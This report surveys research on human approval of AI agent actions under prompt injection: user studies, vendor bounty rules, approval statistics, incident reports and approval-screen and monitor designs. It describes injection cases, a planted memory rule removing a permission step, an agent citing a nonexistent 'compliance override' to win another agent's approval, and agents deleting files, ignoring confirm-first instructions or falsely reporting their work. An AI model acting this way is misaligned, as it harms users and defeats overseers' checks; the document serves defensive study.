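Li and colleagues attribute most of the failures to what they call task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for threats. One IT professional was "more focused on solving problems" and so missed the warnings, and only 24 per cent of people shown the static notice confirmed seeing it. The explanation fits older experiments on automation, in which people overlooked failures mainly when they had other work to do. But Li and colleagues did not vary the workload, so they cannot tell whether the cause was a lack of attention or a lack of visible evidence. Participants' reported stress made almost no difference.

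Participants who were confident they could spot problems with AI noticed 8.0 per cent of attacks, about the same as less confident participants (8.9 per cent). Those who rated the agent's output as inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24.3 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for the others. Li and colleagues take this as support for a "security mindset" of active scepticism. However, the same questionnaire asked about consistency and about anything unusual, so participants may have given the output a low consistency rating because they had already noticed the attack.

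Technical professionals noticed slightly less than other participants under all three warnings, which Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts check the quality of what an agent produces but trust how it works without checking. The evidence for a paradox is thin, because at the reported group sizes the differences of three to four percentage points are within the range of chance, even when all three groups are combined. In the most striking case, none of the professionals noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others, which may be only three people out of 37.

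The researchers also steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the medical and coding tasks, so professionals may have faced a different mix of attacks. The safer conclusion is that technical knowledge did not visibly protect people, as with browser warnings.

### Noticing and refusing

People asked to approve the agent's actions might have done better or worse than these percentages. Most of the tasks involved using a document or advice, and the email agent sent the personal information without asking anyone. If it had first shown participants the recipient and the full message, many might have refused. A prompt about one action directs attention to that action, whereas Li and colleagues asked people in a questionnaire to recall whether anything in a whole task had seemed odd.

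People can also refuse an action without suspecting an attack. A passenger may delete a mention of heart surgery from a flight booking because the airline doesn't need to know. Others notice a problem but carry on, as in the title of *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of people who set up Windows security options with a chatbot's guidance.

The rates are hard to interpret even as measures of noticing. Every task contained an attack, so the study does not show how often people would have reported something odd in an uncompromised agent's work. Participants who saw the alert may have answered "yes" or "unsure" just because it had appeared. The sample questionnaire also ends by revealing the manipulation and asking how severe it was. Completing one would have given participants reason to be suspicious when answering the next, which could have raised the rates.

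The results do support the narrower claim that people who judge an agent by its output seldom notice that someone has hijacked it. An approver who sees only the agent's own account therefore has little basis for detecting a hijacking, which is a reason to test approval screens that draw their evidence from other sources.

Of the participants, 52 per cent wanted agents to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, and 61 per cent wanted real-time warnings. The study gives no evidence that confirmation would have protected the participants who wanted it.

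### Checking the wrong things

More scrutiny does not always help people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that raised no error. The researchers tracked their gaze, physiological signals and actions. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

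That experiment had no attacker, but an injected action would pose the same difficulty. A user could open report.csv and carefully check that the columns add up without learning whether the auditor should receive the file.

An agent can also influence what people want. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an AI agent. Agents with a hidden aim shifted people's preferences towards harmful options, and also giving the agents established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm. If this carries over to prompt injection, an attacker may only need to give the agent an aim, without telling it how to persuade. However, the participants were choosing among options, not approving actions, and an approver with a clear instruction such as "summary totals only" should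 be harder to sway.

People did much better in *VerificAgent* (2025), where they could read the planted text itself. The agents in that study save lessons from their work in a memory file for later use. In 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in the file, 13 got past two automatic filters, and human reviewers found and removed all 13. One of the rules, which would have undermined later approval steps, was that the agent should never ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

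Thirteen cases are too few to establish perfect detection, since reviewers who catch 80 per cent of such rules would still catch all 13 about one time in 18. The reviewers also had an easier job than most approvers, because they were told to look for bad rules and a rule that removes the permission requirement looks wrong to any reader. But the setup did not depend on the agent's description of its own memory, which may be why they succeeded.

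A model that approves actions in place of a person can also be misled if it relies on the agent's account. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tried to get another to approve a request, for example by claiming to forward a "binding compliance override" that did not exist. The second agent approved the request in 40 to 44 per cent of conversations with a false claim and in 27 per cent of those without one. The first agent may have lied more in some situations than in others, so the lies may not explain the whole difference.

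### Whether vendors count it as a flaw

Software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and the rules show where each company thinks its responsibility ends. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, has the most explicit position: "Copilot proposes; you decide." If Copilot describes a change and the user accepts it, GitHub attributes the outcome to the user's decision, even if an attacker's text influenced the suggestion. A report is eligible if the change runs without the confirmation that the step normally requires.

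In a May 2026 post about its bounty programme, GitHub applied the same reasoning to the content that users give an AI tool. The company wrote that when someone asks a tool to analyse untrusted code, the security boundary is "the user's decision to trust that content".

Anthropic divides responsibility similarly for Claude Code. According to its documentation, users are responsible for checking that proposed commands are safe before approving them, and Anthropic helps by providing plain-language explanations of complex commands. Those explanations may mislead users if the model that writes them has also read the attacker's text. In the May 2026 version of its bounty policy, Anthropic treated ways around the permission prompt as vulnerabilities and said it was working on a broader fix for them. It held users responsible for the consequences of letting the agent edit files without asking. The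 policy does not mention cases where a user approves a command because the agent described it falsely.

On its severity scale for AI flaws, Microsoft rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as critical if it needs no action from the user, and as important, one level lower, if it needs one or more clicks. Microsoft classes an injection that only manipulates the model's output as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. But the company has warned that manipulated output can look reliable and influence people's decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*.

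In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems, including prompt injection by third parties. To qualify, the attacker's text must make the agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least half the time. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether an attack still counts if the user confirmed the action. Elsewhere, it presents confirmation before purchases and other sensitive steps as a way to help users protect themselves.

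Google had a different reason for not paying. Willison (2025) noted that its bounty page for Antigravity, a programming tool, listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues, which made reports of them ineligible for a reward. Google said it was working on fixes, so it did not treat the problem as the user's fault.

GitHub's position is defensible as a rule for paying rewards. Researchers can steer almost any assistant with planted text, so a company that paid for every demonstration would keep paying for the same finding. Engineers can add a missing confirmation, but they don't yet know how to fix a model's tendency to follow text it should ignore. Refusing a reward also doesn't mean that GitHub is ignoring the danger, since it says it invests heavily in detecting malicious content.

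The position is weaker as an account of responsibility. The outcome can fairly be said to follow from the user's decision if the user had a reasonable chance to see what they were deciding. GitHub's rule treats a developer who accepts a harmful change after reading an accurate description the same as one who reads a false description written under the attacker's influence, though only the first had that chance. The displayed request can also differ from what runs, and the rule doesn't specify whether approving the request counts as the required confirmation for the action that runs.

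Under these rules, GitHub is unlikely to reward a researcher who shows that an agent can talk users into approving a harmful change, so researchers have less reason to look for such cases or report them. The number of recorded flaws of this kind may therefore be low even if approvers are often misled.

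## How people approve agent actions in real products

Companies that sell agents can count how users answer approval prompts about their own files and accounts, but they seldom know which answers were right. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts or none.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

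Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests many users click by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The rate alone can't show whether users click by reflex, because attacks are so rare that someone who refused only injected actions would also approve almost everything. Users refuse 3 per cent of requests, which is much more than the share that are attacks, so they must be refusing many for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach.

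Automatic reviewers are a useful comparison because they don't get tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. The paper's illustrative snapshot covers 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99 per cent. Anthropic reported in March that the reviewer in Claude Code blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. These rates show that a reviewer can examine every request and still approve nearly all of them. They don't show whether the automatic reviewers were more careful than Claude Code's users, because the two groups judged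 different requests.

In the same March post, Anthropic reported that users' approval rate was 93 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7 to 3 per cent in about five months. Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have become less careful, but the product was also gaining new users and new models.

Other records would show more about how closely reviewers pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest if approval is a formality. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with planted proposals. Anthropic has published a rejection rate for real use, but its results with planted commands come only from paid testers.

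### Refusing plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

A plan also gives people more to object to than a single prompt does. Suppose a user has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to any single step, whether it appears in a plan or in a prompt. If the objections are independent, the user will reject about 39 per cent of 16-step plans, even without reading them more carefully than prompts. Plans also involve questions of taste, such as which database to use, that seldom come up when an agent asks to run a test. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the work hasn't started.

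The figure also doesn't show that people would notice an injected step. A user might send a plan back because of the database and overlook an injected line about uploading a file.

Independent data also show that people often disagree with their agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 per cent, mostly with corrections and reports of failures. A language model did the labelling, and people who publish their sessions are probably keener than most. The results concern the agents' work and include no refusal rate for permission prompts. Still, they make it hard to believe that developers generally defer to agents.

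### Turning the prompts off

The 97 per cent covers only the prompts that people still receive. By Anthropic's count, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter, does little harm. But Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything the agent writes. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule lets the agent run almost anything, or only of users with rules, in which case about half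 do.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safety checks off. Trębacz and colleagues blame the friction of constant approval requests, often for mundane network calls or simple scripts. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since people at an AI company presumably know what Python can do.

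An injected script that runs under such a rule never reaches a prompt, so approval statistics do not count it.

People who have used Claude Code more approve its actions by hand less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and intervening instead of approving each step.

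Some users probably do rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. But Anthropic's analysis of automatic approval, published in February 2026, included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. If so, the curve partly reflects differences between users rather than changes in individual users' behaviour.

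Interrupting is also a poor defence against injected actions that take effect at once, such as sending an email. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Anthropic's list of the five most common reasons does not include suspicion of an attack, though Claude itself sorted the reasons and may have put some suspicious users in other groups.

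Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Claude made these estimates from each call and its immediate context, so it could have missed approval steps elsewhere in a customer's software. If the 0.8 per cent figure is about right, an agent takes one or two irreversible actions in every 200 tool calls, on average.

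In some products, agents can act with no one there to approve what they do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, identifies six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then finish the task without human involvement. An attacker could send an email that both starts such an agent and contains injected instructions.

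### What developers say they do

Researchers can ask people directly about their attention, although people may not describe their own habits accurately. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review, and 64 per cent said they often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36 per cent) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21 per cent). This order makes sense for someone worried about secrets, but internet access can also expose an agent to hostile text and let it send data out.

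Developers who carefully checked the agent's code weren't reliably more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finished code can look perfect even if an injected command has sent a password to an attacker, but a careful code reviewer may feel that any mistake will show up in the code.

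Of the respondents who were aware of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because people who approve quickly may run into more trouble.

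The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, self-declared bots and implausibly fast responses, and they did not aim for a representative sample. Their percentages are therefore less dependable than the broad finding that reviewing code and reviewing actions are separate habits.

*Let the Agent Do It?* gives similar self-reports from 107 software practitioners, who could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

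Practitioners in that survey judged requests mainly by the type of action and whether it fit the task. Almost all (98.1 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense as protection against accidental deletion, but injected text usually reaches an agent through what it reads. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task. Checking for a mismatch is the right test for an injected action, although the email with report.csv would pass it.

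### Reports of lost and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Most of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers report software problems, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Harm had occurred in 158 of the reports. The others described attacks that someone had demonstrated or flaws with no demonstrated effect.

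The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the whole set and checked its work. They concluded that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, so some reports involved both. The model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218, so review failures often occurred alongside other failures.

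Approval prompts can be uninformative even for simple tasks. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and Codex asked permission to run a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could also choose not to be asked again about the editing command, which would permit later edits too. Short prompts can be just as opaque. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in that script.

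A user of the coding agent Cursor switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user's decision was reasonable for that one task, but the permission remained in effect afterwards.

These reports can't show how often approval works, because people post about a wiped disk and rarely about a dangerous command they refused. They also can't show how much more dangerous it is to let an agent act without asking. Agents had been allowed to do so in 28 per cent of the reports, which is close to the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed. This similarity doesn't show that bypassing checks adds almost no risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, while Anthropic's figure covers one product in mid-2026. People may also bypass checks mainly for work they consider safe.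 A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per session with and without prompts, for similar work.

The bias also affects which attacks appear. Users notice missing files, but someone whose password an agent has quietly leaked may never find out. Zhong and colleagues say that the cases where the affected user was unaware came from security researchers and typically involved silent credential theft. The 21 reports of prompt injection therefore probably understate its share of real harm, though demonstrations published by researchers raise the number.

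Anthropic compared manual approval with automatic review in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged as suspicious. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in which an automatic reviewer made the decisions. This is evidence that serious mistakes get past manual approval in real work. The size of the gap is less certain, because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task, and the safety systems may not flag both kinds of session equally well.

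### Constant questions or a hidden reviewer

Users' behaviour partly reflects the choices that products give them. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They connected test accounts and folders, repeated tasks under each permission setting, and then checked whether they could withdraw the permissions. Most products either asked for approval often or left decisions to a model that the user could barely see or control.

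ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that required permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Codex also asked by default. Users could switch on an automatic reviewer, but it then applied to every tool in the session. They could not, for example, leave shell commands to the reviewer and personally approve the use of another tool.

The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting did not always make it ask for approval. With this setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The result was harmless because they had asked for the email and nobody had sent it. However, users who select "Needs approval" might believe that nothing happens without their approval. The only stricter option was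 to block the tool.

Withdrawing permission could also be difficult. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office tasks, a session kept its permission to read or delete files in a folder even if the user reopened the session much later. The researchers found no way to revoke the permission within the app. An injected instruction in a reopened session could therefore make the agent read or delete files under a permission the user had forgotten.

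Academic proposals don't yet offer a complete alternative. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems and found three recurring aims: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. No system fully achieved all three. Only three systems asked the user to make decisions while the agent worked, whereas most of the commercial products did. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, which most of the commercial products allowed to some extent.

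Michael and Roesner used test accounts, so they could establish what the products did but not how ordinary customers respond to them. These products also change quickly. Anthropic made auto mode, its automatic reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. Administrators of Enterprise accounts are to get an email before the default changes for their organisations. Michael and Roesner's findings about Claude and Cowork may therefore no longer apply to new sessions.

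People still make some decisions under automatic review. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It also ignores the broadest standing rules while auto mode is on, so Python commands go through review even if a rule allows all of them. According to OpenAI's documentation, automatic review in Codex covers blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders, but requests to operate other apps on the user's computer still go to the user.

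Prompts in these products should become rarer, and a larger share of them will appear after the reviewer has blocked an action. The 97 per cent approval rate dates from when most prompts concerned routine commands, so it is a poor guide to how people will answer the new prompts.

### Incidents in which nobody was asked

In one reported case, an agent deleted a researcher's email even though the researcher had told it to confirm first. Such an instruction is not an approval step, because the model may fail to follow it. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the agent did not follow instructions. In 28 of these, the software had dropped the instruction from the model's working text while shortening a long conversation.

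The researcher's instruction does not show whether the application also had an enforced approval step, or whether that step was switched on. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise does not say whether the assistant in the gym-booking case had an approval step. If it had none, adding one might have stopped the assistant from removing another customer from the waiting list. If the user approved a request that mentioned only the booking, the fix would be a prompt that also described the effect on the other customer.

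Neither case shows how people respond to prompt injection, nor do the examples Anthropic gives from its internal incident log. Those include an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and one that tried to alter a production database, and Anthropic attributes them to an overeager model. Zhong and colleagues count 21 reports of prompt injection, but their totals do not show how many involved a person approving the injected action.

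None of the usage figures from Anthropic or OpenAI show how often people approved or refused actions caused by real prompt injections, and ordinary approval logs don't show which requests were injected. Vendors that investigate confirmed attacks could publish whether the user was asked to approve the action, what the approval prompt showed, and how the user answered.

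## Tests of better approval screens

Approvers who see better evidence catch more bad actions, at least in short experiments. In a November 2026 study, people caught 45 per cent of forbidden actions with a conventional prompt and 76 per cent with a screen that traced where the data came from. With the tracing screen, they also took twice as long over each decision and refused more legitimate requests.

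### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues, whose study supplied the invoice example, recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions, six of which broke the user's restrictions. The actions involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step workflows.

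- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The exact-arguments screen added the details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and every earlier step, in order of time.
- The ledger, which Hossain and colleagues designed, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence.

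| | Conventional prompt | Exact arguments | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the approval rates | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

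The low starting point is relevant to real products because Wang and colleagues found that most of the products that ask for approval of individual operations ask about single commands or calls, much like the two simpler screens.

About two-thirds of the 31-point rise in the catch rate came from people with the ledger telling good and bad requests apart better, and the rest came from them refusing more readily. Given their sensitivity, they would have had a catch rate of about 65 per cent if they had refused legitimate actions only as often as people with the conventional prompt did. Chrome's redesigned SSL warning probably worked mainly by making people more willing to refuse.

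### More facts or a better arrangement

The log gave people more information than the conventional prompt, and this cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the total drop.

The effect of arranging the information better is much less certain. People approved 39 of 120 forbidden actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences among participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the difference at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger might prevent many more mistakes than the log, or it might not help. There is slightly stronger evidence that it saves time, about five seconds per decision, but the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero.

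The ledger did not help in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, but attacks are rare in ordinary use, so catch rates there would probably be lower with any of the four screens. The screens' relative performance may change less than the catch rates themselves, but nobody has tested this.

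### How the ledger traces a file

The ledger never uses the agent's own account of its work. It relies on a monitor, a separate piece of software, which handles the invoice case as follows:

1. A recorder logs the calls that the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects. It logs that the agent selected raw invoice rows and then wrote report.csv.
2. A tracker gives each new file the ancestry of everything that went into it. If a file *z′* is made from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, its ancestry *L(z′)* includes all of *L(z₁)* to *L(zₖ)*. Raw invoice rows therefore stay in the ancestry of report.csv, even if the agent copies or renames the file.
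3. When the agent asks to email the file, the monitor works out the combined effect, which is that material descended from raw rows would go to the auditor.
4. The monitor compares that effect with the user's restriction, "summary totals only". The result is "unknown" if the recorded history is incomplete, "violation" if the effect breaks the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

The screen quotes the user's restriction at the top and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it displays: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The approver can open the log entries behind that statement. The screen omits the monitor's verdict because showing it would have given ledger users a fact that log users lacked.

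In the invoice case, ancestry alone can't show whether the agent's file is acceptable, because a proper file of summary totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor is therefore meant to check how the agent derived the file. This is easy if the agent used a known "sum" operation. It is harder if the agent ran its own script, because a tracker that records only that the script read rows and wrote a file can't distinguish totals from copies.

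Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 scripted violations. It detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate actions. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. It caught 60 under an attack strategy designed to evade it, and 51 when the recorded history had gaps.

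The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked every action it labelled "violation" or "unknown", the number of runs in which a forbidden action took effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. These results look better than those for people using the ledger, although the test cases were different. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear cases to the monitor and sending "unknown" ones to a person, with a note of the missing evidence.

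In the experiment with volunteers, every consequence statement was correct. A real monitor would sometimes leave out a source or describe the wrong effect, and people who rely on its statements might then approve an action they would have questioned if they had seen only the log. Hossain and colleagues say this should be studied next.

### Faster reviews and false confidence

Three earlier studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), show how a helpful screen can mislead. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays a trace, a record of its steps and reasons.

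With the standard trace, people missed small errors that changed the result. Ten of twelve completed attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had guessed the youth price, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed the trace's report that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

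The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable. A hijacked agent's process could look reasonable too, since fetching the invoices, preparing a file and emailing the auditor are the steps the user expects.

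For the last study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the standard trace. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the standard trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. Judging by the published averages, this small gain came entirely from accepting more of the right answers, since people caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones with either interface.

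They did find those errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, versus 3.6 for the standard trace. That difference is based on 11 mistakes with each interface, so its size is very uncertain.

One likely cause is the green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent wrongly reported meeting it. An attacker who controlled the agent could get ticks by making false reports. The ledger avoids this by using recorded events, and people who used it judged their own accuracy slightly better than people who used the log. But they never saw an incorrect statement, so the two studies don't really conflict.

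Other trace viewers also speed up review without necessarily making attacks easier to spot. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's runs in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds using an existing dashboard, but none of them had to approve anything. The viewer in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) builds its display from a coding agent's observable actions instead of its narration, which should make users less likely to be misled. It marks failed actions in red and lets users filter for slow or expensive ones. An email that the agent sends because of an injected instruction would not stand out, because the action succeeds and is neither slow nor expensive.

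### Drawing attention to the decisive field

People sometimes overlook evidence that is already on the screen. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that draw attention to the one field that should decide the answer. The researchers asked people to review online games. One game, on a site the researchers secretly ran, appeared to need extra software from Microsoft. Of the 2,277 people who got as far as the installation dialog, some saw the publisher's name written as "Miicr0s0ft".

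With an ordinary dialog, 61 per cent of people installed the software from the fake publisher and 63 per cent installed it from the real one, so the name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name before installing, 32 per cent installed from the fake publisher and 60 per cent from the real one. Retyping made people much better at telling the two apart and hardly discouraged the legitimate installation.

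Some people read the publisher's name and installed the fake software anyway. Of the 31 who installed it after retyping the name, 23 could pick out the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who installed it despite reading the name often said their antivirus program would protect them. Users of an agent may feel similarly safe if they know an automatic reviewer is also checking its actions.

Retyping had less clear-cut results in a second experiment, in which a game asked for access to the user's computer. It cut approval of a request for all files and folders from 51 to 7 per cent, but also of a harmless request from 57 to 23 per cent. Only about 30 people saw each retyping dialog, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, if an application made every approval this tedious, people might mostly learn to give up.

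In the third experiment, only 14 per cent of people noticed a changed message after dismissing the same box many times. Highlighting the message in yellow on black, which had worked quite well on people new to it, raised the figure to only 15 per cent. Among people who had to retype the message, 74 per cent noticed the change at once, as did more than half of those who had to drag the mouse across the text. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, found that more repetition did not reduce noticing with either of these two designs, although it did with some that merely delayed the user.

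The boxes in those experiments had nothing to do with security, and ignoring them had no consequences. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) addressed the second problem in an online study of 1,236 people. Some earned a small bonus for each correct click and lost everything they had saved if they ignored an important instruction. People were more careful with money at stake, and even more careful for a short time after their first loss, but their attention still declined with repetition. However, answering the boxes was their main task, whereas an approver is usually trying to get something else done.

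If a conventional prompt made users retype a field, they might notice that an agent was emailing a stranger, but they would not catch the problem with the email to the auditor, because no field in that prompt reveals it. The obvious way to combine the ledger with a forced action like this is to make users drag the mouse across its statement about raw invoice rows, but no one appears to have tried it. It would also need software that picks the right field each time, whereas Bravo-Lillo and colleagues knew in advance which field they had altered.

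### Binding the approval to one action

Even a careful decision is wasted if the application then runs something else. European payment law has a well-developed answer to this problem, called dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires it for remote electronic payments because they carry a higher risk of fraud. Its chapter on *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets out how it works:

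- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The code that authenticates the payment must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The payment provider must check that the code it accepts matches both.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Suppose a customer confirms a payment of €200 to a plumber, and malicious software changes the amount to €2,000 or substitutes another account. The code no longer matches, so the bank must refuse the payment. The provider must also protect the information that the customer sees, because a correct code doesn't protect a customer who was shown a false payee. The rule doesn't require a particular technology, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) gives one-time passwords and digital signatures as examples.

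The equivalent for an agent is a fingerprint of the approved content and arguments, which would no longer match if report.csv changed. The ledger's design includes a version of this, with a gate that ties each approval to the arguments the person reviewed.

Payments are an easy case because nearly all the harm a changed payment could do comes from changing the amount or the payee. Shell commands can be harder. If a command downloads and runs a script, a code based on the command covers the web address but not the script's contents, which can change.

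When one approval covers a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the named payees, but the rule's text does not require it to fix how much each payee gets. A user who approves an agent's whole plan at once may leave similar room for changes, unless the application ties the approval to every step.

Binding also doesn't protect a person who approves the wrong thing. A customer who believes a fraudster's bill still gets a valid code for paying it. In the invoice case, if the raw rows were already in report.csv when the user clicked "approve", the application would send them. Number matching on sign-in requests has the same limit.

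The EU is replacing its payment rules. The new regulation will also govern strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October, but the regulation was not yet law when Berryman described the remaining steps in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026).

### What the extra seconds cost

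At the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues, someone who answers 200 prompts a day would spend about 54 minutes a day with conventional prompts or an hour and 50 minutes with the ledger. With the ledger, they would also refuse about 28 legitimate actions a day instead of 17. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the ledger would require roughly 150 extra hours of reading for each additional attack they caught.

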